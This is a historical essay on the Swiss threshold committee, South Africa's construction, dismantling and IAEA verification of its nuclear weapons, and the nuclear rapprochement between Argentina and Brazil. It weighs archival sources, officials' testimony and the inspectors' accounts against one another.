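This accident is unlikely to have ended Switzerland's nuclear ambitions, although an Austrian ministry paper, BMK's *Das Kraftwerk und die Bombe*, credits it with ending them for the time being. The Federal Council had declined to pay for the preparatory work almost five years earlier. Lucens could also have helped only with the plutonium route, and the planners had preferred enriched uranium since 1963 because it was cheaper. When the government later closed Diorit, a heavy-water research reactor at Würenlingen, the chief of the general staff called the loss militarily harmless.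 He wanted to concentrate on enrichment, so the finance ministry's refusal to fund centrifuges set back a Swiss bomb more than the explosion at Lucens did.

### A treaty and a committee

Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969, which the National Museum attributes to pressure from the superpowers. Celio, while defence minister, had thought it wrong to sign without getting something in return. Switzerland did not ratify the treaty until 9 March 1977. In November 1976 the foreign minister, Graber, complained to a parliamentary committee of "a certain confusion" among members who were still discussing a Swiss nuclear force (Graber 1976, *Kernwaffenvertrag*).

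In April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its defence ministry created a working committee to keep the country at the "threshold", with enough expertise to build a bomb if the treaty collapsed. This hedge had a very small budget. From 1970 to 1972 the committee cost 67,949 francs, including the pay of two physicists. It met 27 times in almost twenty years.

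The committee's members even lost track of the uranium. They discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store some as a precaution, but nobody mentioned the five and a half tons already stored in Wimmis. In 1981 the Federal Council placed that stock under international safeguards. On the last day of 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the cabinet confirm that Switzerland still wished to be a threshold country. The minister showed little enthusiasm. The committee eventually voted, with one abstention, to request its own dissolution, which the government granted on 1 November 1988.

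The National Museum describes these years as the continuation of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Stussi-Lauterburg, writing for the government, had reason to make the work look harmless. But the budget and the number of meetings support his account, because two physicists and a committee that met less than twice a year could not have built a bomb.

### How the option lapsed

The museum blames a lack of uranium, technology, scientists and money. These shortages were real, but they resulted partly from earlier choices. Ministers refused to fund the search for uranium, the work on centrifuges and a larger staff, and each refusal made the next step harder. They could refuse each of these without saying that Switzerland should not have the bomb. The 1958 declaration stayed in force while Switzerland lost the means to carry it out.

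Signing the NPT in 1969 was a decision, and the treaty bound Switzerland in law from 1977. But the government had already declined to pay for the weapon it was giving up, and the new committee let supporters believe that the option survived. Sweden's parliament, by contrast, had accepted in 1968 that nuclear weapons were against the national interest. The Swiss approach was easier politically because no minister had to defeat the officers in an open argument. But it gave other countries less assurance, because a cabinet that had never rejected the bomb could have started paying for it again.

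### Did Switzerland have a rival?

Switzerland went without nuclear weapons even though its most likely attacker, the Soviet Union, had them throughout this period. Jan Sejna, a Warsaw Pact general who fled to the West in 1968, later claimed that the alliance's plans from 1963 included a strategic attack on Switzerland at the outbreak of war. Swiss planners suspected such plans but did not know of them. They feared a general European war, in which the Soviet Union would also have been fighting NATO and a few dozen Swiss bombs would have made little difference to the outcome.

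The Soviet threat cannot fully explain why the Swiss wanted a bomb. Austria was also neutral and lay closer to the Soviet bloc, but it campaigned for disarmament, according to a comparison of the two countries published by E-International Relations. Part of the Swiss military believed the country needed its own bomb to protect its neutrality.

When neighbouring France acquired nuclear weapons in 1960, Switzerland did not follow. Bindschedler's condition had been met, but a new defence doctrine in 1966 again made the decision depend on whether nuclear weapons spread further. The French bomb did not frighten the Swiss as a German one would have. The threshold committee existed for an emergency such as West Germany arming itself while the NPT broke down. West Germany never built a bomb, so Switzerland never had to decide whether to build one in response.

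## Why did South Africa build nuclear weapons and then dismantle them, and how was that checked?

When South Africa's government decided in November 1989 to end its nuclear weapons programme, it had six finished devices and parts of a seventh. Engineers took them apart in secret, the country joined the NPT in July 1991, and the government did not disclose the weapons for another twenty months. Because no bombs were left by then, international inspectors had to work from recast metal, old paperwork, waste drums and interviews with the people who had run the programme.

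### The enrichment plant at Valindaba

South Africa mines uranium, and in the 1960s its scientists looked for a way to enrich it at home. By 1969 they had a process that worked in the laboratory. They sent uranium hexafluoride gas mixed with hydrogen swirling through a tube, and the heavier uranium-238 drifted outwards. The tube itself stayed still, unlike a centrifuge. The prime minister, John Vorster, announced the process to parliament in July 1970 and stressed its peaceful uses. Work on a pilot plant began the next year at Valindaba, beside the Pelindaba nuclear research centre near Pretoria.

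Stumpf (1995) describes how the plant ran. Waldo Stumpf headed the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that came to own the plant, and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons. He knew the programme first-hand, but he had an interest in how people remembered it.

An enrichment plant works in stages, each of which passes slightly richer gas to the next. All the stages at Valindaba were running by March 1977, but operators could not draw off the first highly enriched uranium, which was about 80 per cent uranium-235, until January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen inside the plant, and production of highly enriched uranium stopped until July 1981.

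The plant also enriched uranium for civilian reactors, to 45 per cent for the Safari-1 research reactor and, in 1986, a batch to 3.25 per cent for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town. This mix of uses later made it harder to work out how much weapons uranium there should have been.

### When did it become a weapons programme?

In the 1960s the United States was developing nuclear explosives for civilian engineering, and South Africa, with its large mining industry, took up the idea. A committee of its nuclear scientists began to study it in 1969, and in 1971 the minister of mines approved secret research. By May 1974 a small team had test-fired a scale model of a bomb mechanism with a non-nuclear projectile.

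Accounts differ on when the programme's aim became military. An American intelligence report of 1983, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, gives 1973. President F. W. de Klerk gave 1974 when he disclosed the programme to parliament (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). The IAEA also gives 1974 in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), after reading official documents and interviewing the programme's leading staff. Stumpf maintains that the prime minister approved only a peaceful explosive in 1974 and that the official purpose changed in about 1977. Officials of Armscor, the state arms company, gave October 1978, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*.

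The possible causes depend on when South Africa decided to build weapons. Cuban troops began to build up in Angola in 1975, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Safari-1 reactor in 1976. Stumpf argues that American fuel embargoes helped push South Africa into building weapons. That could be right if the decision came in 1977, but not if it came in 1974.

The earlier date has better support, since the IAEA had seen the papers and de Klerk had once been the minister responsible for the AEC. But it makes the motive for starting the programme vaguer. Portugal was about to withdraw from Angola and Mozambique at that time, and de Klerk later cited a Soviet threat to southern Africa. The Cuban build-up in Angola, the threat that Monteiro and Debs emphasise, would then be a reason for continuing the programme rather than starting it.

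### Two shafts in the Kalahari

In 1975 the AEC's predecessor began sinking test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert. It finished one in November 1976 and another in 1977. The superpowers discovered the site in August 1977, apparently from satellite photographs. An American official quoted by the Nuclear Museum was "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing an atomic test. Western governments and the Soviet Union protested, and Vorster ordered his scientists to leave the site. The UN Security Council still imposed an arms embargo on South Africa that November.

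South Africa could not have caused a nuclear explosion there in August 1977, because Valindaba had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. The scientists had built a full-scale device without a nuclear core and planned to fire it with depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, to test the mechanism. After the protests, they left the shafts as they were. A team returned in 1987 to inspect them and built a corrugated iron shed over one.

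### Six devices and part of a seventh

South Africa chose the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, a gun-type device, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium along a barrel into another. Each piece is too small to sustain an explosive chain reaction alone, but the two together are large enough. The Hiroshima bomb worked the same way.

The scientists completed the first device with a uranium core in November 1979. They intended it for an underground demonstration, and it never became a weapon that an aircraft could carry. Armscor then took over weapons production and in 1981 opened a factory called the Circle, 15 kilometres from Pelindaba. Armscor finished a second device in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989.

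Stumpf describes this as an orderly pace that matched the enrichment plant's output, but the IAEA's chronology shows a gap of more than four years after the second device. The agency attributes most of the delay to Armscor's engineering tests, which were meant to keep the weapons safe and secure in storage, during delivery and in accidents.

Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about 200 million dollars at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand was worth much more when South Africa spent the money, so the actual cost in dollars was higher.

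Public figures for the uranium are vaguer. The Independent reported that de Klerk would not say how much weapons-grade material South Africa had left, and the IAEA's reports to its member states do not give a weight. Inspectors interviewed for PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by an American government laboratory, recalled "some hundreds" of kilograms of enriched uranium. Two hundred kilograms enriched to 90 per cent would contain about seven significant quantities.

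A double flash of light over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979 also led to speculation that South Africa had tested a bomb. Both de Klerk and Stumpf denied it. Stumpf points out that South African stations detected no fallout, and according to the IAEA's chronology, South Africa finished its first device with a uranium core two months after the flash. The chronology is evidence against a South African test, but it relies largely on South African records and witnesses and does not settle what caused the flash.

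### A strategy aimed at Washington

In April 1978 the prime minister approved a strategy with three phases. In the first, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. In the second, if its territory came under threat, for instance from Cuban forces in Angola, it would secretly tell the United States or other major powers about the weapons. In the third, if those powers did not intervene, it would reveal the weapons publicly or explode one underground. The government never went beyond the first phase.

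The weapons were therefore meant to influence Washington more than the Cubans or Moscow. South African leaders believed that, mainly because of apartheid, no one would help them if they were attacked, and hoped that the prospect of a nuclear crisis would persuade the United States to help. De Klerk said the government never intended to use the weapons, and Stumpf adds that it expected massive retaliation if it did.

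The hardware went further than this plan required. One device and an open shaft would have been enough for a demonstration. De Klerk called seven the minimum for testing and then keeping a credible deterrent, but Armscor also spent years making its weapons deliverable. When the programme ended, it was completing new laboratories for more advanced weapons, with a building for fitting them to delivery systems. In 1985 the government had limited production to seven gun-type devices and stopped work on plutonium weapons, yet it allowed research on implosion to continue. (An implosion weapon uses explosives to squeeze its core.)

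*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers and finds "doctrinal confusion". Liberman also judges that the threat was remote and that nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it. Although South Africa built six bombs, this makes it a weaker example of a state that disarmed despite a rival.

### Why did de Klerk give the weapons up?

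De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons. He approved its report in principle in November. The first reason he gave, which Stumpf also gives, was that the threat to South Africa had receded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had signed an agreement under which Namibia, which South Africa governed, would become independent and 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. Without those troops, the situation in which South Africa had planned to reveal its bomb was unlikely to arise.

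De Klerk also cited the end of the Cold War. That explanation fits the timing less well, because the Berlin Wall fell in the month he approved the report and the Soviet bloc broke up later. Those events probably confirmed his choice more than they prompted it. A fading threat also cannot explain the 1985 limit, which Stumpf considers possibly the first sign of the reversal, because by his account South Africa's situation had not noticeably improved by then.

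De Klerk's other reason was South Africa's isolation. He told parliament that the bomb had become an obstacle to better foreign relations and that joining the NPT would give the country easier access to nuclear technology. Some benefits came quickly. South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991 after twelve years away, and the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions by March 1993.

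According to Stumpf, earlier governments had not made this bargain because officials throughout the 1980s expected the treaty to bring South Africa little while apartheid remained. Once de Klerk planned to reform the political system, joining the treaty was worth far more to him than it had been to his predecessor, P. W. Botha.

A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to leave the bomb to the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement likely to win a free election. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports de Klerk's denial of this but doubts that his security officials shared his view. The timing gives the explanation some support. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, the day before de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. He signed the order to destroy the weapons on 26 February,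 about two weeks after Nelson Mandela left prison.

But these dates fit de Klerk's account equally well, because he was trying to end isolation through political reform and disarmament together. The handling of the uranium is harder to reconcile with the suspicion. A government determined to keep the bomb from its successors had good reason to send the uranium abroad or dilute all of it. De Klerk's government kept a large stock in weapons-usable form, and the ANC inherited it in 1994, along with the engineers' knowledge. By then, international inspection of the stock made a quick return to weapons difficult but not impossible. Fear of an ANC bomb may have influenced some officials, but so far the case for it as the main motive rests on timing.

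Liberman finds partial support for explanations based on security, the interests of government organisations and international pressure. He also finds that politicians, rather than the nuclear establishment or the armed forces, played the decisive part in both building the weapons and giving them up. Most likely, peace in Angola made the bomb unnecessary, and keeping it would have made it harder for de Klerk to end South Africa's international isolation, as he wanted to do.

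### Dismantling before disclosure

A committee from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force planned the dismantling, and engineers began taking apart the first device in July 1990. They melted down the uranium cores and sent the metal back to the AEC. They cut up or melted the sensitive mechanical parts and blew up the explosive components. De Klerk appointed a retired professor, W. L. Mouton, as auditor to make sure every gram of nuclear material was accounted for. Mouton was independent of the AEC and Armscor, but he answered to the president, and no foreigners observed the dismantling.

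South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, before this work was entirely finished, although De Klerk said it joined afterwards. Stumpf describes the dismantling as essentially complete by the end of June, but the last of the uranium went back to the AEC on the night of 5 September, eight weeks after South Africa joined. The delay did not breach the safeguards agreement, which came into force on 16 September.

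South Africa declared its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA on 30 October. It did not mention weapons and did not have to, because a new member of the NPT must report only its current holdings. *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, examines the reasons for the silence. Stumpf told ISIS that the government feared an earlier admission could lead to confrontation.

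### What inspectors saw in 1992

In September 1991, the IAEA's members asked the director general to verify that the South African list was complete, in addition to checking the items on it. A few months earlier, inspectors in Iraq had begun to uncover a hidden weapons programme.

The first report, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), shows how hard that was. Acting on information, inspectors asked to visit Vastrap, where they found a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor that their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. This was true, but according to Stumpf, a shed of that description covered a nuclear test shaft. The AEC also told the inspectors that it had once picked a site near Mosselbay for a research reactor, which they did not visit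 because nothing had been built. A year later the IAEA reported that the reactor had been meant to be able to produce plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion.

Demetrius Perricos led the inspection team and later described the work with two colleagues in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995). He recalls in the PNNL interviews that South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for. When de Klerk admitted in March 1993 that the country had built nuclear weapons, Perricos was relieved, "because otherwise we would have to say it". The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported at the time that inspectors had not known about the weapons in 1991. They may have had no proof, but the unexplained uranium gave them grounds for suspicion.

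De Klerk told parliament that rumours of a hidden stockpile were damaging South Africa's nuclear exports. A CIA brief written the next day, *South Africa* (1993), concluded that he wanted to end scrutiny at home and abroad. De Klerk invited the IAEA to examine the former programme in full.

### Why completeness is harder to prove

Inspectors check that a declaration is correct by weighing, sampling and counting the items on it. They also have to check that it is complete, which means showing that nothing is missing, but they cannot measure uranium that is hidden from them. Visiting more buildings helps, but finding a building empty does not show whether there is undeclared material somewhere else.

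The IAEA approached the problem from the other end, by calculating how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could ever have made. Enrichment sorts atoms without destroying them. The uranium-235 that went into the plant must therefore equal the uranium-235 in everything that came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

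If the two sides do not match, somebody may have removed some of the product or measured badly. The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy at Valindaba.

Bad measurement was a plausible cause. The plant's managers had weighed and analysed the enriched uranium carefully but treated the depleted uranium as nearly worthless. The depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders, and nobody had mixed their contents evenly or analysed them precisely. According to Stumpf, these cylinders held far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did.

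A small error in the recorded uranium-235 content of such waste can hide enough material for a bomb. Suppose a plant has 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and its records put the uranium-235 content at 0.4 per cent, or 400 kilograms. If the true figure is 0.375 per cent, the waste contains only 375 kilograms. The missing 25 kilograms, which is one significant quantity, could be in an undeclared store.

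### Fifteen years of operating records

The IAEA was lucky that South Africa had kept its records. Safeguards agreements required the country to keep them for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. They showed which parts of the plant had run on which days and what had gone in and come out. Records of electricity use survived from 1980 onwards.

Inspectors used these to reconstruct the plant's production over its whole life, working with hand calculators. This gave them another test besides the uranium balance, since a plant shut for months could not have been making material for a secret store. They asked operators about particular shutdowns and studied technical reports on how much uranium the process had lost through chemical reactions.

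Forged records would have made all of this useless. The South Africans would not let the originals leave the country, but they allowed the inspectors to take samples. Specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, dated the ink and paper and agreed that the records were as old as claimed. The inspector in charge of the reconstruction also trusted them because, after enough time with the records, he recognised the habits of the people who had filled them in, and he did not think anyone could have faked those.

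Measuring the waste was less refined. Thousands of drums of filters, scrap and uranium deposits stood on a hill at Pelindaba, and inspectors needed a representative sample to estimate how much uranium they contained. There were cobras and pythons among the drums, and a drum chosen for the sample could be the last one in the last row.

By September 1993 the new information had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent and that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, instead says the figures matched once inspectors had added uranium from the weapons that South Africa had not reported before. This contradicts the IAEA's audit, which found that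 all the weapons uranium was already back at the AEC and under safeguards when the agreement came into force in 1991.

The agency did not publish the size of the original gap or of the gap that remained, so outsiders cannot tell whether the margin of error could hide a bomb's worth of uranium. An error of 10 per cent in a total of 250 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough to hide that much. The change of government in 1994 offers some reassurance, because the new government was made up of the old one's opponents. They had access to the files and good reason to expose a secret store, and they announced none.

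### Checking weapons that no longer existed

The IAEA also had to establish that South Africa had built six weapons and part of a seventh, and that Armscor had destroyed them all. The agency's usual skills were less useful for this. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert Kelley (2023) recalls that he was the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's staff. As an American, he came from a country that already had the bomb, so he could look at weapons designs without learning how to make one. His part of the work took about 30 person-days in the field.

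Armscor had kept some damaged components and the logbooks recording how its workers built each weapon. Inspectors compared the serial numbers on the parts with the logbooks and with handwritten lists of what the engineers had dismantled. Perricos recalls spending about four days in a vault full of paper. Most of it was in Afrikaans, which he could not read, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who knew Dutch. The serial numbers matched, but Armscor had no records of how it dismantled the demonstration device, or any of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments.

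South Africa had already destroyed many other papers. De Klerk ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and his officials finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the programme. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is to keep evidence until somebody has analysed it thoroughly. But a drawing that proves what a weapon looked like can also help someone build another. Faced with this dilemma, the inspectors asked South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months in case they had further questions, and then to destroy it. Perricos describes following trucks full of documents into the desert, where the papers were burned.

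South Africa gave inspectors access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf puts it, and granted every visit they requested. Kelley reports two exceptions that both sides agreed on in advance. Inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers who had broken sanctions, because people still in South Africa might have faced prosecution. They also could not ask about the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the weapons, because the answers would have exposed conventional military secrets.

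Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspections. But they left untested de Klerk's claim to parliament that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. The IAEA recorded, without naming the supplier, that the AEC had received some tritium in 1977. The South Africans told inspectors that they had not used it in weapons work and that it later went into commercial light sources.

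In July 1993, workers filled the two Kalahari shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete while inspectors watched. The agreed standard was that reopening the shafts should be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

### What the IAEA concluded, and when

The agency reached its conclusions over almost twenty years. The dates below come from its own reports and from Kelley.

| Date | What the IAEA concluded or finished |
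|---|---|
| September 1992 | It found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but reported apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants |
| September 1993 | It judged the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with production, and found no sign of surviving weapons parts; the discrepancy at the second plant, which made reactor fuel, was still open |
| 1995 | It had officially completed verification of the 1991 declaration |
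| 2004 | It ended special monitoring of former weapons sites and equipment |
| 2010 | It concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for |
| 2012 | It finished measuring the last difficult waste containing highly enriched uranium |

The 2010 conclusion was possible only because South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002. It came two years before work on the waste was finished. Kelley treats the leftover drums and filters as an accounting problem, which seems fair, since by then nobody thought South Africa was rebuilding its weapons.

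The country also had secret chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that only the nuclear dismantling went through international verification. American teams destroyed much of South Africa's missile capability under a separate arrangement with Washington.

According to Kelley, the IAEA in the late 1990s lost the files on its daily work in South Africa, and when some turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. Perricos says that his notes went into the director general's safe and that he does not know what became of them. Anyone repeating the check today would have neither the South African originals nor most of the inspectors' records.

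South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection, and it has used the material to produce medical isotopes. Kelley attributes this permission to the trust South Africa had earned by cooperating. When Libya abandoned its weapons programme a decade later, the United States took away even a storage cylinder of uranium gas.

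## Were Argentina and Brazil racing for the bomb, and how did they come to open their plants to each other?

By 1976 generals ruled both Argentina and Brazil, and each country's armed forces had plans for a war against the other. Both countries were building nuclear industries and refusing to join the NPT. By the end of 1991 their elected governments had set up a joint agency to inspect all the nuclear plants in both countries. Whether this ended an arms race or only a quarrel between neighbours depends on what the two countries had wanted from those plants.

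### The evidence for a race

Since the 1960s, Argentina and Brazil had resisted both the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America. They thought such rules would hold back their technology and protect the states that already had it. In the Tlatelolco talks they insisted on a right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful engineering, although the same devices could serve as weapons.

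Both countries then worked on enrichment in secret. Argentina built its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. In 1978 it announced that it would build a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. In March 1979 Carlos Castro Madero, the naval officer in charge of Argentina's atomic energy commission, told reporters that the country could build a nuclear weapon if it wanted to.

In 1979 Brazil started a nuclear programme, later called the "parallel programme", with separate laboratories for the army, navy and air force. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) reports that the programme bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and got its core funding by trading uranium concentrate to Iraq for oil. The navy built enrichment centrifuges at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported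 that the air force had drilled two large shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the north of the country, to test nuclear explosives.

Some Brazilians said openly that they wanted a bomb. In April 1985 the newspaper Folha printed a claim that Brazil would have one by 1990. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the inspection proposals, attributes the claim to a former military minister, while the chronology by Mallea and colleagues lists the source as anonymous. That September another newspaper reported that an army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, supported building nuclear weapons. In October Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

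In an estimate of September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly (2015), American intelligence analysts warned that if Argentina built a nuclear device, Brazil might try to get its own "as quickly as possible". Some scholars describe the two countries as caught in a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other into taking more. On this view, each developed nuclear technology as insurance in case the other built a bomb.

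### What the officials remembered

The University of Birmingham concluded that Argentina and Brazil had "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry". In March 2012 it ran a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro with a Brazilian foundation, where researchers questioned seven former officials about what they had thought at the time. The researchers had given the officials about 200 pages of archival documents.

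Roberto Ornstein, a retired naval captain who had run international affairs at the Argentine atomic energy commission, compared the competition between the two countries' nuclear scientists to sport. They had once raced to open Latin America's first research reactor. Argentina won by a few days, he admitted, because it inaugurated its reactor before it had finished the tests. Ornstein thought the armed forces planned for war partly to justify their budgets, and implied that Brazil was a more plausible enemy for Argentina than Uruguay.

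Brazilian diplomats disagreed about how much Argentina had worried them. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who had been the foreign ministry's spokesman, remembered the announcement about Ezeiza as perhaps the most anxious moment between the two countries. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves said the anxiety soon passed, because Brazilian technicians visited the plant and saw how small it was. Argentina also had little fuel it could legally reprocess. The used fuel from its power reactors was under IAEA safeguards, and Argentina needed permission from West Germany or Canada, which had supplied the reactors, to extract any plutonium.

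The announcement about Pilcaniyeu in November 1983 surprised Brazil too. A diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires then examined the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the plant lacked the power to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Brazil's nuclear scientists worked harder on their own enrichment project, so the two countries were competing for technology, but there is no sign that the Brazilian government ordered a weapon in response.

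### What can the documents settle?

The organisers found that the former officials tended to tell a smoother story than the documents supported. Both governments like to present their nuclear cooperation as a complete success, because this helps them resist more intrusive international inspection. Six of the seven witnesses were diplomats, and no Brazilian military officer took part, although the armed forces ran the parallel programme. Spektor (2015) acknowledges in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that documents about that programme are scarce. He also moderated the meeting, helped to edit the transcript and wrote the Americas Quarterly article, so these accounts are not independent of one another.

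There is better evidence about how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other's nuclear work than about whether either intended to build a bomb. Diplomatic cables and each government's response to discovering the other's secret work make it fairly clear that neither treated that work as an emergency. In April 1982, for example, Brazilian intelligence could not tell whether Argentina had the ability or the will to build a bomb, but Brazil kept cooperating with Argentina.

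But a country may want a bomb for prestige, or to bargain with a great power, without fearing its neighbour. After Argentina lost the Falklands (Malvinas) war to Britain in 1982, some of its officers discussed whether nuclear weapons would help secure the islands. The shafts at Cachimbo in Brazil are hard to explain unless somebody in the air force wanted to test an explosive. In 1990 Brazil's science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page classified plan for a weapons programme.

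Spektor finds that the Brazilian officers who wanted a weapon never had much political influence. The navy won most of the authority and money, and it argued against a bomb because it wanted reactors for submarines. Brazil was most likely hedging, while a minority of its officers hoped to go further. Argentina was acquiring the same technology, and there is even less sign that it planned a weapon. The two countries had to overcome a good deal of ordinary hostility, but not much fear of each other's bomb.

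### The dam on the Paraná

Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel of the 1970s was over Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná river, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Brazil expected it to supply about 30 per cent of its energy. Argentina planned its own dam with Paraguay further downstream, at Corpus, and feared that Itaipu would make it unworkable. Some Argentines imagined a "water bomb", in which Brazil would open the gates and flood the plains downstream.

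Nuclear engineers were on better terms. In 1973 a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, visited Argentina's new nuclear power station at Atucha. A delegation from Brazil's war college followed in 1974, a few weeks after India tested a nuclear explosive. Castro Neves, a member of the delegation, asked the director, Jorge Cosentino, how long the uranium stayed in the reactor and how often the operators replaced it. The answers mattered because fuel taken out early yields better plutonium for weapons. After five or six such questions, Cosentino told him not to worry, because "we're not building the bomb". Castro Neves later admitted that he had been trying to find this out.

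Cosentino proposed that the two countries cooperate. Argentina ran its reactors on natural uranium and Brazil had chosen enriched uranium, so their engineers could learn from each other, and working together would counter foreign accusations that either wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister took the proposal to President Ernesto Geisel, who wrote on the memorandum that nothing could happen until the two countries had resolved their other disputes, including Itaipu. Four attempts to draft a nuclear agreement failed between 1967 and 1979.

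American pressure gave the two governments a common grievance. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium. After becoming American president in 1977, Jimmy Carter tried to stop the sale of the most sensitive technology and sent Warren Christopher to Brasília with his demands. Christopher returned eighteen years later as secretary of state and told Lampreia that the earlier trip had been "the biggest mistake in my life". A 1978 law barred American nuclear exports to countries that would not put all their plants under international safeguards. Carter's administration also held back fuel for a research reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. Argentina publicly defended Brazil's deal with the Germans, which surprised Brazilian diplomats.

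Argentine officials told the Rio meeting that they had built Pilcaniyeu because of Carter's policy. Brazil's parallel programme was partly a response to the same restrictions. So although American pressure helped bring the two countries together, it also helped create the secret plants that later needed inspecting.

João Figueiredo, the general who became Brazil's president in March 1979, had lived in Argentina as a child and wanted to settle the dam dispute within a year. Most of the agreement was ready when he took office. Castro Neves recalled that the negotiators had been arguing over a 50-centimetre range in the water level when they realised that this was also their margin of error. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed in October 1979, and both dams could go ahead.

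In May 1980 Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935. He and the Argentine president, General Jorge Videla, agreed to exchange experts and work together on civilian nuclear projects. Both governments were military dictatorships secretly learning to enrich uranium, and neither had agreed to let the other inspect anything.

### The Falklands war and the return of civilian rule

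Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported the Argentine claim to the islands. Though officially neutral, it represented Argentina in London, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* argues that suspicion between the two armed forces began to fade with this help. Both forces began to prepare for threats from outside the continent. By 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

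The defeat also brought down the military government in Buenos Aires. In November 1983, a few weeks before they left office, the generals announced that Argentina could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu. They wrote to Figueiredo first, and he replied with congratulations. Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987, when its president sent a personal envoy to Buenos Aires before announcing that Brazil could enrich uranium too.

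Raúl Alfonsín, who took office as Argentina's elected president in December 1983, moved nuclear policy from the atomic energy commission to the foreign ministry. He wanted better relations with Brazil and could not afford an arms race. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally suggested that the two countries renounce nuclear explosions together. Argentina accepted, but Brazil's foreign ministry had to withdraw the idea because nobody else in the Brazilian government would support it.

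Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985, but Tancredo Neves, whom Congress had chosen as president, died before taking office. His deputy, José Sarney, had close ties to the military and had not won a popular vote. Alfonsín met him that November at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border. Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipu dam right away, and the two presidents went.

The presidents also signed a declaration on nuclear policy, which their ambassadors to the United Nations, Muñiz and Maciel (1986), circulated in a *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives*. The presidents repeated that they would develop nuclear energy "solely for peaceful purposes" and set up a joint working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. Argentina had wanted the text to mention bilateral safeguards, but the Brazilians refused, so it refers only to "mechanisms" to protect peace, security and development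 in the region.

### Presidents at the enrichment plants

The report about Cachimbo nine months later could have ended these talks. Brazil quickly gave Argentina a note saying that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who handled nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, told the Rio meeting that Argentina did not ask for further reassurance because relations were so good. This restraint kept the talks going, but it also meant Argentina accepted a probably false explanation that an inspection might have exposed.

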